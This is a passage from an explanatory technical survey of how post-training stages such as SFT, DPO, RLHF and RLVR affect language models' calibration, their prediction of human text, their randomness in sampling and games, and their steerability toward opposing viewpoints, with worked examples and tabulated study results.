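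## Checking whether the model's probabilities still match how often it is right

A factual question usually has one right answer, so a model's answers can become less varied without becoming less accurate. But repeated samples may then reveal less about which answers are uncertain. Suppose a base model names Canberra as Australia's capital in 95 of 100 samples, but splits 60 to 40 between two dates for an obscure battle. A user who samples several times can see that the date is less certain. If training makes the model give the same answer every time to each question, the user can no longer see that difference.

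In a calibrated model, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Measures of variety can't show whether a model is calibrated, because they don't depend on whether the answers are right.

### Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions. It gives its chosen option a probability of 90% every time and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points above its accuracy, so it is overconfident.

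Real models are surer of some answers than others. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten bins of 10 points each, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one below it and an underconfident one above it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

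ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If the same model also answered 100 questions at 60% confidence and got 60 right, its ECE would be ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins and can be close to zero even when a model's confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the 100 questions above, the Brier score is 0.25, and it would fall to 0.21 if the model's confidence were 70%.

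Some papers use "calibration" for a different property, whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. This depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Raising scores of 60% and 80% to 90% and 95% keeps their order, so a model can become badly overconfident without any change in this measure.

### One temperature for every answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early source of evidence on RLHF, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their RLHF model was poorly calibrated, but that a single temperature adjustment largely corrected the miscalibration.

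In the two-option example, a probability of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between the two options' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Dividing the logits by 2.5 reduces the gap to 0.88, which gives a probability of about 71%, close to the model's 70% accuracy. The same option still has the higher probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

If one temperature undoes most of the damage, training has probably done little more than sharpen the probabilities that were already there. The formula for π* shows when this would happen. Suppose the reward for each answer is the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, so that the reward simply favours what the reference model already thinks likely. The optimum is then

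π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which is the reference model at a lower temperature. With β = 2/3 the exponent is 2.5, and dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. Real rewards also favour some answers for other reasons, and no single temperature can undo that. A temperature of 2.5 would also turn a well-calibrated 60% into 54%, so the correction helps only if training has inflated all the probabilities in the same way.

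OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also documented that RLHF harmed calibration. Few developers have published calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found none. Most current evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who mainly study open models.

### Why cross-entropy training can calibrate a model

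*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that has only learned to predict tokens might also be calibrated about what its replies mean. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings, so the probability of any one of them understates the model's confidence in Paris. The team therefore groups replies by meaning. If 35 of 50 sampled replies mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the team records the model's answer as Paris and its confidence as 70%.

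Their argument starts with a theorem that has a short proof in simplified form. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c in its top answer, and let a be the fraction of these it gets right. Multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by e^τ, where τ can be positive or negative, and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to one. The average cross-entropy loss on the correct replies then changes by

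−aτ + log(c·e^τ + 1 − c)

The first term reflects the fraction of questions on which the top answer is correct, and the second comes from the rescaling. The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in τ in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, no value of τ lowers it, because the expression rises on both sides of zero. So the model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. For the model with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, the best adjustment would lower its confidence to 70% and reduce its loss by 0.22 bits per question.

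The next step assumes that pretraining leaves no improvement the model could easily have learned, as did the earlier explanation of why base models tend to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues cite proofs of weaker versions of this claim. The assumption is fairly modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible.

The last step is to show that the adjustment is easy to learn. To make every wording of "Paris" less likely, a model has to start changing its probabilities at the first token, before it has written an answer, so it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. The team proves that a model with such estimates throughout the reply needs only a small extra computation to make the adjustment. The theory therefore predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can estimate in advance what it will answer, whether or not that answer is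 correct.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument applies to it too, at least for questions like those in its training data. It doesn't apply to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which optimise different objectives. Models trained with these methods could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

### How an accurate reward makes a model overconfident

The formula for π* gives a stronger reason to expect miscalibration. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives one option 70% and the other 30% on a large group of questions. Under RLVR's pass-or-fail reward, the average reward is 0.7 for the first option and 0.3 for the second, because the model can't tell which questions in the group are the exceptions. With β = 0.1, this gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the first option's probability to 99.2% at the optimum.

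This change helps users, because sampled answers from the new model are right almost 70% of the time, compared with 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) for the reference model. But the new model's confidence is 29 percentage points above its accuracy, and its cross-entropy loss on the right answers has risen from 0.88 bits to 2.11. The reward was correct on every question, so better raters or a better reward model wouldn't have prevented this.

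### What 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted from their theory that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, and that reward and preference training can break this calibration. They also predicted that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break it, because the model often can't predict its final answer before it starts reasoning.

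They tested open models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia and hard factual questions. Each prompt included five examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, written reasoning. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Combinations of model, question set and reply style gave more than 650 evaluations.

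Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Larger models weren't noticeably better calibrated, and it made little difference whether they replied with a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The paper's abstract says that post-training "systematically breaks" calibration, which is a stronger claim than the paper's finding that many settings were miscalibrated.

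The gap was sometimes large. On competition mathematics, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of about 0.02 to 0.03 when it answered directly, while the post-trained version's error ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, depending on the reply style. To reach an error of 0.95, a model must be nearly certain and almost always wrong, so that figure may reflect the format as much as the model's confidence. The team notes that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when asked for a single word, and it excluded those replies from the short-answer tests in mathematics.

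Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one. Base models and reasoning models can therefore both be poorly calibrated when they write out their work, and researchers can't attribute all of that miscalibration to reinforcement learning.

To test the explanation, the team trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how often each model would give each answer. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also better calibrated. Most of the poor results came from chain-of-thought, so the test is stronger evidence for the theory's explanation of why reasoning matters than for the claim about rewards.

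The most direct support for the claim about rewards comes from Mistral-7B and the two Zephyr models trained from it. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. Including the SFT model separates the effect of DPO from that of SFT, which comparing only the base model with a finished chatbot can't do. However, this evidence comes from one series of models with a single DPO run.

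### Olmo 2 after each stage

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 through its training stages on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They measured confidence in three ways. One was the average probability of the tokens in a reply. Another was agreement among sampled answers, calculated from the entropy of their meanings. The third was the confidence that the model stated when asked. These are the calibration errors for each:

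| Confidence signal | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

Token probabilities became less reliable at each stage, while the other two signals became more reliable. The first row fits the usual view that preference training harms calibration, but the rest of the table doesn't.

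SFT probably worsened the calibration of token probabilities more than the later stages did. DPO and RLVR together raised the calibration error by about 0.05, from 0.163 after SFT to 0.212. SFT added more than that if the base model's error was below 0.11, which is likely because Tan and colleagues describe the base models as well calibrated on these questions. This is hard to reconcile with the Mistral comparison, where the SFT model remained fairly well calibrated.

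Part of the disagreement may come from measuring confidence by average token probability, which isn't the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.6. If the model puts the same answer in a sentence with four other tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to 0.91, although the answer's own probability is still 0.6. A model that learns to reply in predictable sentences can therefore seem to have become more confident. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by counting answers with the same meaning.

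Tan and colleagues also fitted a temperature to the post-trained models, using questions with known answers. On TriviaQA, this reduced the final Olmo 2 model's error from 0.212 to 0.029, so Kadavath and colleagues' finding still applies to a recent model. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the error was about 0.09 higher on average when the temperature was fitted to a different set of questions than when it was fitted to the same set. The sharpening varies too much between sets of questions for one temperature to correct it on all of them.

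Base models' calibration also varies between sets of questions. When Tan and colleagues used the base models' token probabilities to judge the post-trained models' replies, the calibration errors were between 0.03 and 0.11 on TriviaQA. They were between 0.23 and 0.32 on Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine. The Natural Questions errors are still lower than the post-trained models' own, which were between 0.44 and 0.56, but they are far from zero.

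### When supervised fine-tuning causes overconfidence

In theory, SFT should leave a model well calibrated only if the test questions resemble the training data and training stops before the loss on new examples rises. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them for accuracy after that loss has started to rise. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT's SFT model past that point.

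Ordinary SFT data can also harm calibration if its example answers state facts that the base model doesn't know. Training on them raises the probability of giving specific answers where the model could only guess, and the model may then learn to guess confidently on other questions too. This explanation for the Olmo 2 results is plausible but not established. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration.

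*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) studies SFT without preference training. The researchers fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics, and tested 12 confidence scores before and after. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse and 104 got better. Of the significant changes, 43 were for the worse and 47 for the better. Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement between samples tended to become underconfident.

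In one case, a model was asked whether lightning ever strikes the same place twice. Before SFT it correctly answered yes, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards it answered no, with a score of 0.70.

These results are evidence against the claim that SFT always preserves calibration or always harms it. The evidence is weaker than 216 comparisons would suggest, because the 12 scores for each pair of model and task come from the same fine-tuning, which leaves only 18 separate pairs. The study also can't show how far confidence has moved from accuracy, because it measures how well confidence ranks good replies above bad ones.

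### Three kinds of confidence in a finished chatbot

A finished chatbot can be overconfident in its token probabilities, in its sampled answers or in how certain it says it is. Users normally see only the last. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with RLHF.

Tan and colleagues' results mostly agree. They tested three post-trained models on five sets of questions, and stated confidence had a lower error than token probabilities in 13 of the 15 combinations. The average error was 0.29 for stated confidence, 0.36 for agreement among samples and 0.37 for token probabilities. Asking the model for its confidence helps, but an average error of 0.29 is still too large for a user to rely on the stated figure.

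Agreement among samples has its own weakness, because it can depend on the question's wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that a model can give quite different answers to paraphrases of one question. Fifty samples from one wording may all agree, even though another wording would produce a different answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They asked about every option, including the wrong ones. The post-trained versions were prompted with their chat templates, and the averages below are over the six models.

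| Confidence signal | Base model error | Post-trained model error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all four signals worse. For the letter probabilities, the team also tested the post-trained models without their templates, and the average error was 0.19. Most of the added error therefore comes from the changes to the weights, and the template adds a little more. The comparison doesn't show how much of the error from the weights is due to SFT and how much to the stages after it.

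The table seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, since stated percentages have nearly three times the error of letter probabilities. The difference comes at least partly from the questions. Tian and colleagues looked at confidence in the answers a model would actually give, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate confidence in each of four options. A model that answers "85%" every time has an error of 60 points on this test, because only 25% of the options are right. The test reveals a real inconsistency, since confidence in four competing answers should add up to 100%, but it is less informative about how far to trust a chatbot's confidence in the answer it chose.

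### Overconfidence in the model's own replies

The same team tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked how likely each answer was to be right. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, by 16 points on the "true" test, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated levels. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have made confidence higher for answers in the user's turn.

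The effect on stated confidence was 46 points in one Qwen model but under 3 points in Llama 3.1 70B. In OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2, the effect was 8 to 22 points, depending on the signal. On MMLU, the researchers put each option in the assistant's turn, including options the model would never have chosen. So attributing an answer to the model was enough to raise its confidence, whether or not it had any basis for the answer.

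Preference training can also teach a model to sound confident. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models used for PPO often score confident replies higher, whether or not they are correct.

Under the formula for π*, even a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model words an answer with "definitely" half the time and "probably" half the time, and the reward model scores "definitely" 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, π* uses "definitely" 88% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. A reward model without this bias could prevent the problem, but not the overconfidence that comes from an accurate reward.

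### "Probably" every time, or "yes" four times in five

Janus argued in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that extreme confidence in particular outcomes goes against the pretraining objective, which rewards calibration. One commenter defended narrow answers from an assistant. They argued that if a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80%, the model should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest.

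The commenter is right about what most users want. Suppose "yes" is correct for 80% of questions like this one. A model that says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, regardless of which is correct, is right in only 68% of samples, and no single reply shows the user that the answer is uncertain. A model that always says "probably" has almost no entropy on this question but expresses the uncertainty accurately, so low entropy alone is not evidence of poor calibration.

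The sampling test is also likely to miss hedging. Nakkiran and colleagues reduce each reply to a short answer before counting, so "probably Paris" would likely count as "Paris". An assistant that gave this reply in all 50 samples would get a confidence of 100%. If such answers were right 80% of the time, the test would measure 20 points of overconfidence, even though the assistant's wording was accurate. Some of the overconfidence that the test finds in chatbots could therefore be harmless, although the prompts left little room for hedging because they asked for short answers or single sentences.

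The defence works in practice only if the model states in words the uncertainty that its probabilities no longer show. The Olmo 2 results give it some support, since the error in stated confidence fell as the error in token probabilities rose. But the final model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 points, hardly better than its token probabilities. Current models seem to be much better at settling on one answer than at saying how doubtful it is. A reward model that favours confident wording would also train them to drop words like "probably".

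The defence also doesn't cover tasks that call for a random draw. Suppose a story says that a bag holds 80 red marbles and 20 blue ones, and the model has to continue after a character takes one out. The marble should be blue in about a fifth of continuations, and "probably red" would be a strange thing to write. Always choosing red is the best guess for any single draw, but it doesn't reproduce the proportions in the bag.

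*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tests models on prompts that imply the odds of each option. Instruction tuning raised the total probability given to the relevant options, but the split between them was generally still wrong, and sometimes worse than simple baselines. Some models favoured whichever option came first, and others favoured the one with the higher number. In a later test, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* finds that GPT-5.2, unlike GPT-5.1, always gave the likelier option more probability, but neither model's probabilities matched the stated odds. GPT-5.2 would therefore suit a user who wanted the best guess, but it would give the wrong frequencies in a simulation.

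## Checking whether the model can still predict and imitate other people's text

Researchers rely on a model's ability to match proportions, which the marble story requires, when they use the model to estimate how probable a document is, simulate survey respondents, or write from a viewpoint it wouldn't take by default. Pretraining trains this ability directly. Post-training mostly favours good answers, so the ability could weaken without tests of helpfulness detecting the loss.

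### Scoring documents the model didn't write

The simplest test compares the checkpoints' average losses on documents that none of the models trained on. Each loss is computed from the probabilities that a checkpoint gives to the actual next tokens, so the test requires no sampling. If the base model's loss is 3 bits per token and a later checkpoint's is 3.5, the later checkpoint typically gives the actual tokens about 30% less probability, and the difference adds up to 500 bits over a 1,000-token article.

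Papers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. In this example it rises from 8 to 11.3. The same rise in perplexity corresponds to a smaller increase in loss when the starting perplexity is higher. Going from 6 to 10 adds 0.74 bits per token, while going from 20 to 24 adds 0.26.

The difference in loss between two checkpoints on the same documents equals the difference in their forward KL from the distribution of those documents. That difference can grow during RLHF even while the reverse-KL penalty stays small.

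It helps to run the test both with and without the chat template, counting only the document's own tokens. Post-training rarely uses text without the template, but a news article is unusual in an assistant's turn, so a high loss with the template may only reflect that. If the loss in either format is as low as the base model's, the model can still predict text and only its default behaviour has changed.

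### Worse prediction, even of chat

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with chat models built on them, using nine collections of text that included Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news, instructions and conversations with assistants. The chat models predicted all nine worse than their base models did, even the conversations, which are the kind of text closest to the chat models' own training data.

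Li and colleagues call all the chat models RLHF models, but they probably use the term loosely, since the usual chat version of OLMo-7B at the time was trained with DPO. They report no results for an SFT model or for different uses of the chat template, so the comparison shows only the combined effect of post-training.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) found that perplexity was more than 4 higher for Llama-2-7B-Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 higher for the DPO version of OLMo-7B. It also searched for kinds of words and contexts on which one model predicts better than another. It found 26 for the Llama pair, and the chat model did better on 17 of them despite its much worse average. The post-trained models were better at predicting conversational and set phrases, such as "have a word with", while the OLMo base model was better at predicting some specific names and words.

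*Information Capacity* (2025) found that post-training made models worse at compressing plain text, especially the latest models. Compression measures prediction because an ideal compressor needs about as many bits as the model's total loss on the text. The paper also notes that some base models had synthetic instruction data in their pretraining. Comparisons with those base models may understate the damage, because these baselines have already moved towards chat.

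### Whether further training brings prediction back

A model could rank the possible next words correctly but still predict text badly because its probabilities are too extreme. Li and colleagues tested this with a score that depends only on the ranking. Models guessed the last word of a story passage, and the score was the number of wrong guesses a model ranked above the right one.

| Llama 2 | Right on the first guess | Average wrong guesses |
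|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Adjusting the temperature helps with calibration but can't fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the larger chat model's top predictions were almost as good as its base model's, and most of its loss came from words further down the ranking.

The team then fine-tuned the base and chat models on each collection of text, and the chat models were still worse at predicting it. Li and colleagues claim only that prediction is not trivial to recover, and the experiment supports about that much. A model that starts further behind may need more training to catch up, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the original knowledge is gone.

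OpenAI had run into a related problem with InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called this an "alignment tax". Their remedy added a pretraining term to the objective:

E[R] − β · KL(π || π_SFT) + γ · E[log π(pretraining text)]

The last term rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary documents, and γ sets its weight. Adding this term made the drops in benchmark scores much smaller without making raters like the replies less, and it worked better than raising β. This makes sense because β only pulls the model towards the SFT model, while the new term trains it to predict pretraining text directly. But the benchmarks measured performance on tasks, so a model that recovers those scores may still predict arbitrary documents worse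 than its base model does.

### The phrases that long replies share

Chat models concentrate probability on fewer tokens when predicting their own text than when predicting other people's. Li and colleagues had each model continue text it had generated. The chat models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On human text, the chat models gave non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. A researcher who measured token entropy only on human documents could therefore miss the collapse in entropy on the models' own text.

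To see how this certainty affects long replies, the team sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They used a top-p of 0.9 for the chat models and 0.7 for the base models, which gave similar proportions of distinct n-grams. The chat models still repeated far more long phrases across replies to the same prompt. On average, the most common run of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60% of the chat model's replies, and about a quarter of its replies shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

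Li and colleagues lined up the replies with software that biologists use to compare proteins and DNA. The chat models' replies shared stretches of text, which the researchers call anchor spans, in the same order, with more varied text between them. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and end of the replies. Base models showed no such structure in the examples, but a base model given a bare question may not write an answer, so the difference is partly one of format.

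Li and colleagues suggest that anchor spans act as a blueprint that lets the model plan ahead. A model that writes long replies has to avoid text it can't continue well. If each token has a 1% chance of sending a reply off course, about 87% of 200-token replies will go wrong somewhere, so keeping to familiar phrases is safer. But this strategy removes uncertainty that a model needs to keep when predicting human documents. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed capacity can't avoid some trade-off between writing long replies and predicting human text.

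The evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence for repetition. The team trained linear predictors on the internal states of Llama 2 7B to guess tokens up to three places beyond the next one. These predictors did better on the chat model's states than on the base model's. But the chat model's text is easier to predict, so they would do better even without planning. Stock phrases in the SFT answers could produce the same anchor spans.

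### Random numbers and games

Some requests call for unpredictable answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 Base and four post-trained versions. These included the Tulu 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning, so the effect of each stage can be examined separately.

They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. All the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models slightly favoured it too, so post-training probably amplified an existing preference. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from equal frequencies than the base models' answers. Among the post-trained models, the SFT model came closest to equal frequencies.

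When a model wrote ten numbers in one reply, the frequencies became more even, and at the 70B size the Tulu models came closer to equal frequencies than the base model did. But the post-trained models evened out the frequencies by avoiding repeats. For every post-trained model, the most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which occurs only about once in 650 attempts when ten numbers are drawn at random from this range. The base models usually had three repeats, as random sequences do.

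This predictability makes the models easier to beat in games. In rock paper scissors, the models played an opponent that could see their probabilities and countered the most likely move. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the most likely hiding place. The scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
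|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tulu after DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tulu, finished | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |

SFT accounts for most of the damage in hide and seek, and DPO accounts for most of it in rock paper scissors. The final reinforcement learning stage adds little further damage in either game. The most harmful stage therefore depends on the task, even when the models and training data are the same.

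West and Potts also ran contests between four-line poems by the base model and two finished chat models. People judged a base-model poem the most original in all four contests, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four contests are too few to show which model writes better poetry, but they suggest that overall preference ratings can fail to reflect originality.

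### Drawing from a distribution and simulating a population

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds a steadier decline across Olmo 2's training stages. It measures the total variation distance between the distribution a model is asked to sample from and the distribution of its outputs. A model that always output "heads" when asked to simulate fair coin flips would score 0.5.

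| Olmo 2 stage | Distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| RLVR | 0.442 |

SFT and DPO worsen performance about equally. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which its developers describe as having had SFT but no RLHF, was also 0.26 further from the target than its base model, so the decline can occur without preference training. The base models weren't reliable either. The three that were compared with instruction-tuned versions all failed on every target with five options.

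A model may encode a distribution that it can't sample from. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models encode real-world distributions. In every pair, the instruction-tuned model did at least as well as its base model, although all the models did poorly. Asking a chat model for the percentages and drawing from them with ordinary software may therefore simulate a population better than sampling answers from the model directly.

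Opinion surveys test both abilities at once, because a model has to know a group's views and reproduce how they vary. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the probabilities nine models gave to survey answers with the answers of people in the United States. They found large differences, which persisted when they prompted the models for a particular group's views. Their post-trained models had been trained with a mix of supervised and reinforcement learning, so comparing them with base models can't show which method caused the differences. In later survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, SFT on real answers restored human levels of variety, which shows that the data matter at least as much as the method.

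### Training on one side of a value dispute

Survey studies of finished models can't show whether training removed a viewpoint or the model never represented it well. Dierking and colleagues' experiment can, because they trained models toward one side of questions about cultural values and tested them along the way. Their roughly 3,000 questions concerned everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and each had two answers reflecting opposite ends of one of six values. They trained separately for each end of each value and kept all questions about work and family for testing.

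They took three measurements:

- **Default:** how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no viewpoint.
- **Steerability:** how often it followed both viewpoints, each when asked.
- **Recognition:** how often it could pick out which answer expressed each of the two viewpoints.

Steerability and recognition both require success in both directions, so random guessing would score 25% and always choosing the trained side would score zero. Before this training, Llama 3.1 scored 88% on steerability and 76% on recognition. Three passes of SFT made its default almost entirely one-sided and cut steerability to 0.9% and recognition to 11%. Results for work and family were almost the same.

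The models kept more of the other viewpoint when they answered in their own words. A judge model scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 fully expressed the requested view and 4 was neutral. When asked for the untrained side, the models averaged 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end. So models that nearly always picked the option that didn't match the requested view could still, on average, argue for that view. The fall to 0.9% measures how strongly the models had learned to choose certain options more than how much they had forgotten about the opposing view.

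The same problem affects the recognition test. It presents the two options again, so a model with a strong habit of choosing one of them will fail even if it can tell them apart. Dierking and colleagues interpret most failures as an inability to recognise the matching answer rather than a refusal to give it. Their test can't rule out a third explanation, that the model's habit overrides the question.

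One-sided training doesn't always reduce recognition. In a smaller experiment with American political surveys, training Llama 3.1 on the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition was already low before this training, so it could not have fallen much.

### Weaker penalties and divided raters

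DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 also shifted the default and reduced steerability and recognition. Here β is the penalty weight, the inverse of the β that Dierking and colleagues report. With DPO, the default was almost entirely one-sided at every β, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% only at β = 0.05. A model with a very narrow default can therefore still adopt the opposite view when asked.

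With RLHF, the model chose the trained side more often as the penalty weakened, on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001. Steerability on multiple-choice questions also fell faster with a weaker penalty. But when the models wrote their own answers, the steering score fell further with the stronger penalty, to 4.31 at β = 0.1 compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001, where a third of the answers were too malformed to count.

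The design of the RLHF experiment may explain part of this. Training rescaled the probabilities of the two options to sum to one before computing the reward and the penalty, so nothing kept their combined probability high. DPO's loss similarly does not stop probability from moving to "Biscuit". At β = 0.1, the final models gave the two full answers a combined probability of only 0.19. The penalty in ordinary RLHF covers every possible reply, so these runs are a poor guide to how β affects steerability in a real chatbot.

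The team also reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the questions used to train the reward model. The reward model still favoured the majority side on nearly all questions, and at the weakest penalty the language model's default was about as one-sided as with unanimous labels (93% against 92%). With a 55/45 split, the default still reached 70%. Moving from frequencies to scores therefore turned a 75% majority among the labels into nearly unanimous output.

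### Restoring recognition, and setting a target mix

Dierking and colleagues then took the Llama 3.1 models that SFT had made one-sided and trained them only to identify which answer matched a stated viewpoint. Recognition returned to 94% and steerability to 95%, though by default the models still chose the side they were trained on in SFT on 90% of questions. In free text, steering worked slightly better than it had before either round of training. Recognition and steering prompts look alike, so some of the improvement in steering may be transfer between similar tasks. But the models recovered after a small number of updates, which is hard to explain if SFT had erased the other viewpoint.

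That repair leaves the default narrow. For questions on which a developer wants several viewpoints to appear by default, the team proposes another objective:

E[R] − β · KL(π || π_ref) − w · KL(p || q)

Here p is the mix of viewpoints in the model's replies, q is the mix the developer wants, and w is the weight on matching it. The optimum keeps the usual RLHF proportions among replies that express the same viewpoint and changes only how common each viewpoint is:

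p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, where α = w / (w + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would express one side 99% of the time and the developer wants an even split. The new objective's optimal split is about 91 to 9 when w equals β, and about 61 to 39 when w is nine times β. If β falls towards zero while w stays fixed, ordinary RLHF eliminates the lower-scoring side, but the new objective keeps both. For example, if the best rewards on each side differ by 0.2 and w = 1, the split approaches about 55 to 45.

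A language model has to judge which viewpoint each reply expresses. The method matches the mix of viewpoints across all relevant prompts instead of within each one, so a model could meet the target by always giving one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. In two trial runs, the KL divergence from the desired mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, while rewards still shifted the default on another value. The team hasn't tested whether the method preserves steerability.

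Ordinary instruction tuning may also reduce steerability. Sorensen and colleagues, who developed the Spectrum Tuning method, found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks, as cited by Dierking and colleagues.

### A conditioned predictor or a policy

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a pretrained model as a predictor of the data that its training would have collected. A prompt conditions the model, which then predicts what would follow if that text had appeared in the world. The paper suggests that fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, can also condition the model, in line with the Bayesian reading of π*. On this view, a chatbot still predicts text, conditional on that text being a good reply. The paper leaves open whether this describes RLHF models well.

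Alternatively, a preference-trained model may be a policy, meaning that it chooses what to write and its probabilities no longer estimate what someone else would write. This distinction matters for safety as well as for forecasting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues for relying on predictors, but its argument assumes that each output is the best available prediction and that the model never picks an early output to make later ones easier to predict.

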